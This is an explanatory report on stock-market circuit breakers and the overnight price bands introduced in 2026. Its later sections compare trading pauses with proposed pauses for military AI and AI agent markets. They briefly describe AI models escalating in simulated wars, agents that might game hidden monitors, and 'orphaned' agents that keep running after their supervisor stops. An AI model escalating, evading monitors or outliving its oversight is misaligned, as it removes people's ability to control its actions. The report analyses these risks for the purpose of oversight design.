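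The wider limit is an improvement, because traders who see a future stuck at −7% at least know that a halt at the opening bell is likely, though they still can't see how much further prices would fall. Before the open on 16 March, SPY's highest and lowest prices were almost 10% apart, so even the new limit might have been too narrow that morning. Optiver had instead asked for a 10-minute halt followed by a five-minute auction, so that futures could restart at a lower price.

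Letting futures restart first is a deliberate exception to the principle that linked markets should stop together. It gives people a current price for the index before they have to price 500 separate stocks. This might have helped on 9 March, when 28 NYSE-listed stocks in the index had still not traded after the halt. But people who want to sell stocks may sell futures during those five minutes instead, as happens when only one of two linked markets is open. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, because the new sequence has never been used in a real crisis.

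### No halt since

The market-wide circuit breaker has not stopped trading since 18 March 2020. The S&P 500 came fairly close to triggering it on 4 April 2025, when the index fell about 6% after President Trump announced broad tariffs.

The S&P 500's worst day since then was 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, when investors feared that newly elected officials would slow construction of AI data centers. The index was down 3.9% at 1:46 p.m. (Associated Press, *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026) and closed down 4.36% (Stevenson, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*, 2026). Selling driven by the same fears triggered South Korea's circuit breaker the next morning. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). Neither fall was much more than halfway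 to the US trigger.

No Level 2 or Level 3 halt has taken place under the current settings. In 2019, while preparing for the first test of how to open on the morning after a 20% fall, the listing exchanges discovered that they had planned different procedures. They agreed on a common one in March 2020 and tested it that September. In November 2026, IEX was still revising its rule for restarting after a Level 3 halt, according to an SEC list of exchange filings.

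## Overnight trading from December 2026: price bands without automatic pauses

Limit-up/limit-down (LULD) and the market-wide circuit breaker work only during regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. That mattered little while hardly anyone traded US stocks at night. On 6 December 2026, five exchanges began trading 23 hours a day on weekdays. A simpler version of LULD now applies from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Its price bands stay fixed all night and never trigger a pause automatically.

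### How trading moved into the night

Private venues offered overnight trading before the exchanges did. The largest, Blue Ocean, has historically handled roughly 85% of overnight volume, mostly for foreign investors and firms trading with their own money, according to *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (Randall, 2026). Overnight trading grew from about 0.1% of the dollar value of US stock trading in 2021 to about 0.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

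The exchanges wanted a share of overnight trading. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) describes the move as mainly for overseas investors. In winter, 9 p.m. in New York is 11 a.m. in Tokyo and Seoul. The SEC approved nearly round-the-clock weekday trading for 24X in November 2024, NYSE Arca in February 2025 and Nasdaq in April 2026.

In *Application of 24X National Exchange LLC for Registration*, SIFMA asked the SEC how the limit-up/limit-down rules would work if exchanges traded around the clock. The exchanges later proposed rules for overnight volatility in Amendment 27, which they filed on 27 May 2026 and the SEC approved on 5 August.

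Most private venues had already adopted 20% price limits without a common rule. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges call this an organic response to the risks of trading at night. Before 2010, by contrast, exchanges did not copy each other's halts. One likely reason for the difference is that a venue loses almost no business by rejecting a few extreme orders, whereas a halt sends all its orders elsewhere.

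The private limits differed slightly because each venue chose its own reference price. Blue Ocean, for example, used the last sale on an exchange as of 7:30 p.m. Amendment 27 gives all overnight venues, public or private, the same bands.

### Setting the bands

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes how the bands are calculated and published. Each stock has two reference prices, its official closing price and the price of the last sale of at least a round lot (usually 100 shares) on any venue as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. The listing exchange calculates the bands and sends them to the SIP by 8:55 p.m., and the SIP publishes them before trading starts at 9 p.m.

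Suppose a stock closes at $50, the company reports good results, and the last sale at 7:45 p.m. is at $54. The lower band is 20% below $50, or $40.00, and the upper band is 20% above $54, or $64.80. If a venue used only the $54 price, its lower band would be $43.20. Using the $50 close as well leaves more room for the evening's gain to reverse, but it also lets the stock fall about 26% from its last sale price before it reaches the band.

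The bands also have a minimum width. Each must be at least $3 from its reference price if the stock closed at $1 or more, and at least $1 away if it closed lower. For leveraged products, the exchange multiplies both the 20% and the minimum by the leverage. If the price doesn't change between the close and 7:45 p.m., the rules give these bands:

| Closing price | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|
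| $50.00 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| $50.00, fund with triple leverage | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| $10.00 | $7.00 | $13.00 |
| $2.00 | No effective limit | $5.00 |
| $0.60 | No effective limit | $1.60 |

The exchanges added the $3 minimum because 20% of a very low price may be only a few cents. But $3 is more than 20% of the price of any stock below $15, and it removes the lower limit entirely for stocks at $3 or less. A $2 stock can rise 150% overnight, although its daytime band is 20%. MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) says that a stock basically can't move more than 20% overnight, which is wrong for stocks below $15.

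The overnight bands end at 4 a.m., and the daytime bands don't begin until 9:30. The exchanges left this gap so that prices could react freely to the results many companies publish early in the morning.

### What happens at the edge of the band

When a stock reaches its overnight band, trading can continue. Venues must prevent trades outside the band, but buyers and sellers can still trade inside it for as long as they can agree on a price.

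The listing exchange can halt a stock if it thinks a halt is needed to keep the market fair and orderly, for example when orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt lasts until the overnight session ends. During the halt, exchanges reject new orders instead of collecting them for an auction. If an exchange halts a stock at 10 p.m., investors can't trade it for at least six hours, which in Tokyo means from noon until at least 6 p.m.

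Exchanges also halt trading in some stocks all night for administrative reasons, such as a stock split or merger. Stocks listed on NYSE Arca and two of its sister exchanges resume trading after these halts with an auction at 8 a.m., according to NYSE.

The overnight rules differ from the daytime ones in almost every respect:

| | Regular hours | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Band for a large stock above $3 | 5% around the recent average price, for most of the day | 20% beyond the two reference prices, or $3 if wider |
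| Movement of the band | Follows the price | Fixed until 4 a.m. |
| Price stuck at the band | Pause after 15 seconds | No automatic pause |
| Restart after a stop | Auction, usually after five minutes | No restart until the session ends |

Unlike the daytime band, which limits how fast a stock can fall, the overnight band limits the total fall. A large stock can lose 20% in a second at night, but it can't fall further until 4 a.m. Such bands would have blocked the one-cent trades of 6 May 2010, but would still have let Procter & Gamble fall from $60 to $48 without interruption.

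A separate rule makes such a plunge less likely by allowing only limit orders overnight, so a careless seller can't send a market order that uses up every bid in a thin order book. Randall reports that Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told clients this rule should slow excessive moves. But Sosnick also saw a new risk, because short sellers don't have to locate shares to borrow before selling them overnight.

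### Why the exchanges chose a fixed band

The exchanges gave practical reasons for the design. Traders who used the private venues already knew the 20% limit. The SIPs' operators were busy with other upgrades, including the change to overnight trading itself, and a band that the listing exchange calculates once a night requires little work from them.

The exchanges left out automatic pauses because they expected too few orders at night for an efficient reopening auction. This is a good reason, since a pause is supposed to give buyers time to arrive, and few may arrive at 2 a.m. in New York. Restarting trading at a price that doesn't balance buyers and sellers can also cause problems, as it did in August 2015.

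Another problem with a moving band at night is that many stocks hardly trade. SIFMA's *Building the Roadmap to 24/7 Trading* (2026) reports that about 100 securities account for roughly 90% of overnight volume, and that only 174 stocks traded every night over a five-month period. For most other stocks, a five-minute average would often be based on one or two trades, or none. Even in the stocks that trade every night, the gap between bids and offers is about three times as wide as during the day. In some less active stocks, it is 10 to 20 times as wide.

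These arguments are much weaker for the 100 or so busiest securities. They probably trade often enough for a moving band, and a 20% limit is very loose for a large company. *Member Poll Results* from MEMX, one of the exchanges that now trade overnight, recommended 10% for Tier 1 stocks and 20% for Tier 2. Amendment 27 uses one percentage for both because the exchanges thought it would be easier to understand at first.

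### Can a fixed band leave prices stale?

On 17 September 2026 the SEC held a roundtable on preparations for 24-hour trading. Participants warned that the bands could leave stocks trading at unrealistic prices, according to *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026).

Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose lower band is $40, announces at 11 p.m. that its main product has failed. Investors now think the stock is worth $30. Nobody will pay $40, and trades below that price aren't allowed, so trading stops. For the next five hours, the latest published price is at least $10 too high. At 4 a.m. the band disappears and the stock drops to $30. During the day, a pause and a reopening auction would probably have established the new price within minutes. With an overnight halt, investors would at least know not to rely on the old price, but they still wouldn't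 have a new one.

Stock index futures had this problem in March 2020, when the E-mini was stuck at its overnight limit while SPY kept falling.

The risk is probably greatest on Sunday nights. Markets are closed all weekend, so both reference prices date from Friday. Two of the four market-wide halts in March 2020 came on Mondays after major weekend news. Overnight trading also opens at 9 p.m. on most weekday holidays, according to Cooley's *24-Hour Trading*, so on a Monday holiday the reference prices could be three days old.

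The bands should affect few securities on ordinary nights. The exchanges studied trading on Blue Ocean, using moves of 18% as a proxy for hitting the bands because the venue already rejected orders 20% away. On an average day, the bands would have affected no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks, which together made up less than 0.1% of volume.

That suggests the bands would do little harm in normal conditions, but an average is a poor guide to a crisis. Pauses on 24 August 2015 were more than 30 times as frequent as on a typical day. The exchanges also acknowledge that their data leave out the orders Blue Ocean rejected, which would best show how often the limit blocks orders.

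The exchanges described the fixed bands as temporary when they filed the amendment, and the SEC approved them as "a measured, first-step". The exchanges plan to study overnight trading in 2027 and replace the bands by the fourth quarter. They expect the new bands to move when a price is stuck at the edge, so that the upper band, for example, would rise if the best bid stayed there long enough. The SIP would calculate the new bands, and the percentages might be smaller and differ between large and small stocks.

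A moving band would answer most of the objection, because prices could catch up with news without an auction. Until the bands can move, investors will still face the problem. The exchanges will report on the bands every quarter, but a calm year would provide little evidence of how the bands work in a crisis. The SEC received no comments on the amendment before approving it, and the critics spoke up only afterward, at the roundtable.

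### No market-wide halt at night

The market-wide circuit breaker does not operate overnight, according to Optiver's guide *5 things you should know about*. If the market fell 12% at 2 a.m., only the price bands on individual stocks and the listing exchanges' power to halt particular stocks would restrain trading in shares.

E-mini futures can't trade more than 7% below their reference price overnight, while SPY can fall 20% before it reaches its price band.

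In a severe overnight selloff, the E-mini could be stuck at its −7% limit while stocks kept falling. Market makers who use futures to hedge the shares they buy would lose that hedge and would probably bid less. Sellers who couldn't trade futures would turn to SPY, as they did in March 2020, or to individual shares. A tighter band on stocks would narrow the mismatch, but it would also make stale prices more common.

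If the S&P 500 were still down 7% at the open, the daytime breaker would halt the market almost at once, as it did on 16 March 2020. Overnight trading strengthens Optiver's argument for measuring falls from the opening price, because investors will have had all night to trade on the news. The argument is weaker for the many stocks that barely trade at night.

### The first session

The new session opened at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe, MEMX and 24X took part, according to TechSpot's *Wall Street goes (almost) always-on* (2026). Trading continues until 8 p.m. the next day, and the exchanges then close for an hour of maintenance, as the Associated Press explains in *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026).

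The exchanges seem to have attracted little new business on the first night. MarketWatch's *How 23/5 stock trading is going* (2026) reports that volume in S&P 500 stocks from 9 p.m. to the regular open was about 51% higher than in the previous Monday's premarket session, which started at 4 a.m., but lower than in either the preceding Thursday's or Friday's. Nasdaq and the NYSE did not provide their overnight volumes.

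Bruce Markets, one of the largest private overnight venues, traded 174 million shares that night, in line with the previous month. That figure may count both the purchase and the sale in each trade. It came from Mike Treacy of Apex Fintech Solutions, which clears Bruce's trades. He doubted that the exchanges would drive out the private venues, but expected them to attract large institutions eventually.

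Neither news report mentions a stock reaching its band. The S&P 500 fell only 1% on Monday, so the first session barely tested the bands.

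## Trading pauses as a model for limits between military or AI rivals

Writers on war and on artificial intelligence often cite the Flash Crash as a warning about machines that act faster than people can follow, and the trading halts that followed as a possible remedy. The comparison works fairly well for AI programs that do business on one company's platform, but badly for armies, because nobody can stop both sides at once.

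### From flash crashes to a flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war". Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human approval. If two armies each fielded thousands of armed drones, one side's drones might misread a movement and fire, the other side's might fire back, and the fighting could spread along the front before any commander knew how it started. In an article republished by his think tank, CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there is "no good way to do that in warfare", since nobody can call a timeout.

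Scharre says senior US officers want to keep people in control, but he thinks competition may force them to give up that control. If a rival's machines make worse decisions but make them sooner, an army that waits for human approval may lose. Warships have had automatic missile defenses since at least the 1980s because crews can't react in time, and he expects this kind of machine control to spread over several decades. He finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone would impose one.

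He also gives an example of how time to think can help. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought there was about an even chance that they were real. But he knew the system was new, and a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* cites psychological research to argue that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. If that's right, a five-second pause like CME's would be too short to help a commander, but five minutes might be enough.

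In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a battlefield circuit breaker. Treaties would require every military AI system to include one. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the fighting escalated too fast, all sides' autonomous weapons and the AI systems that advise their commanders would pause or scale back attacks. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could see what was happening.

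Brown, Gould and Hamilton write that investigators found high-frequency trading to be the main driver of the Flash Crash, whereas SEC and CFTC staff stressed a large sell order in a market already short of buyers. Fast traders did make the fall worse, but the crash is weaker evidence that unsupervised algorithms will escalate than the three writers suggest.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes more direct evidence, an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The result also has little to do with speed. A model that escalates because it calculates that escalation is to its advantage will probably do so again after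 a pause, unless a person or another system overrules it.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Proposals for AI agents are closer to the stock market. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions such as ordering goods or negotiating a price. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another too fast for humans to oversee directly.

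In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and other researchers at Google DeepMind describe a circuit breaker for a market of AI agents. It might trip when transactions between agents suddenly become much more frequent, when one group of agents acquires an unusual share of resources, or when agents create new tools unusually fast. It would first respond locally, for example by raising transaction costs or limiting how often particular agents can send requests. As a last resort, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once the overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

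This breaker would respond to more kinds of trouble than a stock market's, which responds only to prices, but it would be harder to set. A surge in transactions could come from a runaway loop or a holiday sale, and agent markets have no long history like the S&P 500's to show which surges are abnormal. Businesses know when a 15-minute stock halt will end, but a halt that lasts until someone has explained the problem could leave them waiting for days.

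Hammond and colleagues suggest "enforced pauses in interactions between systems" when their behavior passes certain thresholds. Another option is to make agents go back to their previous strategies. Stock exchanges can stop a firm's program from trading, but they can't make the firm go back to an earlier version of it.

Some dangers may call for a price band instead of a halt. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated markets in which AI sellers undercut one another in a destructive price spiral, and found that "stabilizing firms" could prevent the spiral by keeping their prices above cost. Like a price band, such a floor lets trade continue. In a real market, though, sellers who agreed to hold up prices would look like a cartel, so the platform or a regulator would have to set the floor.

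### Are existing halts enough for AI traders?

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need a new kind of circuit breaker or kill switch that could restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She did not specify a threshold for such a stop or how long it would last. Seers (2026) notes that the speech followed years of insistence that existing frameworks could deal with AI risks. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for a kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

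Other institutions have been less specific. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) lists "enhancing circuit breakers" among possible responses to AI. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) calls for stronger oversight of AI-driven trading and better information about strategies that move together.

Breeden said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, suggests that financial firms in general limit what their agents can do on their own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

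Officials worry that AI agents will all react to the same signal by selling at once. European Central Bank researchers worry instead that AI systems will destabilize markets by forming inconsistent expectations. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that these researchers see existing circuit breakers as potentially important. Such halts suit both problems because they respond to price moves, regardless of who caused them or why. But they act late, because the S&P 500 must fall 7% before trading stops, even if the cause was obvious at 2%.

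A kill switch for faulty AI models could act sooner, but someone would have to identify the faulty models during a panic. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) also objects that firms can't simply turn off systems they depend on, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. The US record supports him. On 6 May 2010 and again on 24 August 2015, market makers' own programs stopped trading while other people kept selling, which made buyers harder to find. A switch that turned off only AI traders could do the same on a larger scale. A market-wide halt avoids this problem because it stops the sellers too.

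### The comparison, feature by feature

Pauses work in the US stock market partly because of conditions that other rivals may not share. The table compares them, taking AI agents on a platform that one company runs:

| Condition | US stock exchanges | Armed rivals | AI developers | AI agents on one platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator over all parties | Yes, though futures have another | No | Only within a country or bloc | Yes, the operator |
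| A public trigger | Yes | No | No | Possible |
| A choke point for blocking actions | Yes | No | Partly, data centers | Yes |
| Everyone stops together | Nearly | Very unlikely in combat | Hard to check | Mostly |
| Reversible losses | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Often, inside the platform |
| Little to gain during the pause | Yes | No | No | Usually |

A platform operator can act as both the SEC and the exchange, since it writes the rules and handles every message. The operator loses this advantage when agents leave the platform. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organization governs, agents from several organizations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. Agents on the open internet are more like armed rivals than brokers on an exchange, at least in how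 they can be stopped.

Rival armies have no regulator with power over both sides, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognize. But they slightly misdescribe the stock market by crediting the New York Stock Exchange with central control. When the NYSE slowed trading alone in May 2010, other exchanges kept trading. Exchanges now stop together because the law requires it, and no comparable authority can compel both the United States and China to stop.

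The S&P 500 makes a good trigger because one company calculates it from published prices and everyone accepts the result. An escalation metric would depend on troop numbers and weapons that both sides try to hide, and each side would have a reason to manipulate it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that an aggressor might stay just below the trigger while achieving its aims. It could also seize a bridge quickly and then deliberately set off the pause before the defender can counterattack. They suggest letting defenders respond in proportion during a pause, but both sides would then claim to be defending themselves.

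A known trigger might also produce a magnet effect, with each side rushing to take ground before the pause. Some commanders did this on 11 November 1918, attacking in the hours after the armistice was signed but before it took effect.

A public trigger is possible for AI agents but may be unwise. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring systems from the agents so that the agents can't game them. Subrahmanyam's idea of a partly random trigger for stock markets is similar and has the same drawbacks for honest users.

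An exchange can enforce a trading pause because every trade on it passes through its computers, and it can refuse to match orders. Military rivals have no jointly controlled system that a missile must pass through. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to the exchange's computers is the large data center. Outsiders can see whether a data center is drawing power, but they can't easily tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

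Stopping everyone at once is difficult even in a market. In March 2020, CME's staff took about a minute to stop futures trading by hand. In a war, the enemy may be jamming the radios that carry the order to stop, and a unit that has stopped can't be sure the other side has. AI agents raise a smaller version of this problem because they delegate work. Reid and colleagues warn of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. An operator therefore has to track every task its agents have handed on, including those on other companies' computers.

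Deaths in a military clash can't be reversed the way exchanges cancel bad trades, and even those cancellations penalize some buyers unfairly. An AI developer can save a copy of a half-trained model and continue later, so a pause in training mainly causes delay, but the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The actions of agents on a platform are partly reversible. The operator can often undo a change in its own records, but as Reid and colleagues point out, an organization can't by itself reverse a commitment to another one. It has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts, all of which are slow.

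The biggest difference is probably what people can do during the pause. A trader can change orders but can't take a rival's customers, because nobody else can trade the stock either. An army can use an hour's pause to bring up ammunition or surround a town. An AI developer that secretly keeps working for six months may gain a lead that its rivals never close, and even an honest one will keep thinking about its next design. The exchanges also had permission to act jointly, while competing developers that agree to stop may have to worry about antitrust law.

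### Can rivals restrain themselves without a referee?

Scharre's objection doesn't rule out every kind of limit, because rivals who fear an accident may keep an agreement that nobody enforces. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea, and some collided. Neither government wanted a collision to start a war, so in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set out signals for ships operating close together. No outside body enforced the agreement, but officers from the two navies met every year to go over complaints, and it lasted through the rest of the Cold War.

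A simple model shows when this kind of restraint can hold. Suppose a side that attacks during a pause gains *g*. If its rival notices, neither side honors pauses again, and each later crisis costs the cheater an extra *c* on average. The cheater counts each crisis as δ times as important as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1, and the chance that the rival notices is *q*. Honoring the pause pays when

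*g* ≤ *q* × δ*c* / (1 − δ).

With *g* = 10, *c* = 2 and δ = 0.9, the future loss from cheating is 18 if detection is certain, so both sides do better by stopping. If the rival notices only half of all violations, the expected loss falls to 9, and a side does better by cheating. The same is true if δ is 0.7, even when detection is certain, because the future loss is then less than 5.

The reply is strongest for skirmishes between countries that expect to face each other for decades and have little to gain from one more attack. Brown, Gould and Hamilton worry most about this situation. The reply is weak when one side wants the war, since *g* is then very large. It is also weak for AI developers who think that whoever succeeds first will win permanently, because they have little reason to care about later rounds.

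Detecting violations is a problem even in skirmishes. A ship's crew could see whether another ship was aiming its guns, but not whether its software contained a working circuit breaker, which an engineer could remove after an inspection. Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors can spend days at a factory checking physical stocks. With a circuit breaker in battle, each side would need to confirm within minutes or seconds that the other had stopped.

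Shared fear of accidents is therefore a good argument for peacetime rules that both sides can follow and monitor, such as keeping drones a set distance from each other's ships, but a much weaker argument for an automatic stop during a battle.

### Pausing a speed race or slowing it down

Even where pauses work, they don't end the competition to be fastest, because the fastest trader still has an advantage when trading resumes. LULD pauses stocks thousands of times a year, but traders still have a reason to spend money on speed.

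Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explained that reason in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $40.00, and a move in the Chicago futures raises their value to $40.02. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy the shares. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise the market maker loses $20. To cover such losses, it quotes a wider gap between its bid and offer, which raises costs for ordinary investors.

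Faster trading doesn't eliminate the reward for being first. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that brief price gaps between the E-mini and SPY typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip by roughly three milliseconds.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill, measured these races using London Stock Exchange records, which included the losers' orders that arrived too late. The average large stock had about one race a minute, and the most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The paper estimates that the races cost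 investors about half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, and that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

#### Delays and batch auctions

IEX's 350-microsecond delay protects some investors from losing these races. Suppose an investor leaves an order there to buy at the midpoint between the market's best bid and best offer, currently $39.99. Prices elsewhere drop, and the midpoint falls to $39.97. A fast trader sends IEX an order to sell at the old price, but a coil of cable delays it, and IEX lowers the investor's price to $39.97 before the order arrives.

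This works only because IEX itself updates the price, without the delay. If a market maker has to send its own message to cancel an ordinary offer, the delay holds up that message by the same 350 microseconds as the orders racing against it, so the fastest trader still wins.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a bigger change, replacing continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived in each interval and match them at one price. In the earlier example, the market maker could cancel its offer at any time before the interval ended. If it didn't cancel in time, the nine buyers would have to compete by offering higher prices, and the market maker would receive close to $40.02.

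In continuous trading, a speed advantage of 5 microseconds can decide every race to trade on news. If auctions are held every tenth of a second (100,000 microseconds), the faster firm benefits only when news arrives in time for it to join the next auction but too late for its rivals. That window lasts 5 microseconds, so news that arrives at random falls within it 0.005% of the time.

Fast traders object that their speed helps other investors, because market makers can offer better prices when they can update quotes quickly. The trading firm Citadel Securities opposed IEX's delay, arguing that investors would send orders for prices that were no longer available. Citadel later sued the SEC over an IEX order type that changes its price when the exchange predicts a price move, and lost in 2022. Batch auctions would also leave a market maker briefly unsure whether it had traded and needed to hedge.

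These objections have some merit. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the harm from races, not the benefits of fast trading, so their figures can't show that fast traders do more harm than good overall. But much of a market maker's need for speed comes from the race itself, and a delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter to a pension fund. The harder problem is getting every exchange to change. If one exchange ran auctions while the others traded continuously, traders who needed immediate execution would send their orders elsewhere, much as they did when only the NYSE slowed trading. No major US exchange has replaced continuous trading with batch auctions, so their effect on the whole market is untested.

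For AI agents, slowing every action may be more useful than occasional pauses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modeled on financial transaction taxes, to discourage agents from flooding a market with requests, though they admit it has risks and downsides. They also worry that careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time.

Batch auctions could reduce the disadvantage of taking time for safety checks. Suppose an agent spends 200 milliseconds checking that an order is safe. In continuous trading, it would lose every race to an otherwise identical agent that skipped the check. With one auction a second, it would miss an auction its rival made only if the news arrived in roughly the last 200 milliseconds before that auction, which would happen about a fifth of the time. A platform operator could impose batch auctions on every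 agent, so no customer would fall behind by accepting them.

Armies have no common auction, but they can agree to keep weapons in a state that makes them slower to use. If both sides store nuclear warheads away from their missiles, an advantage of a few seconds matters much less, because preparing a launch takes hours. Inspectors can also check a storage site more easily than software. But in a crisis, one side could start putting warheads back on its missiles, and if the other noticed, both could race to finish.
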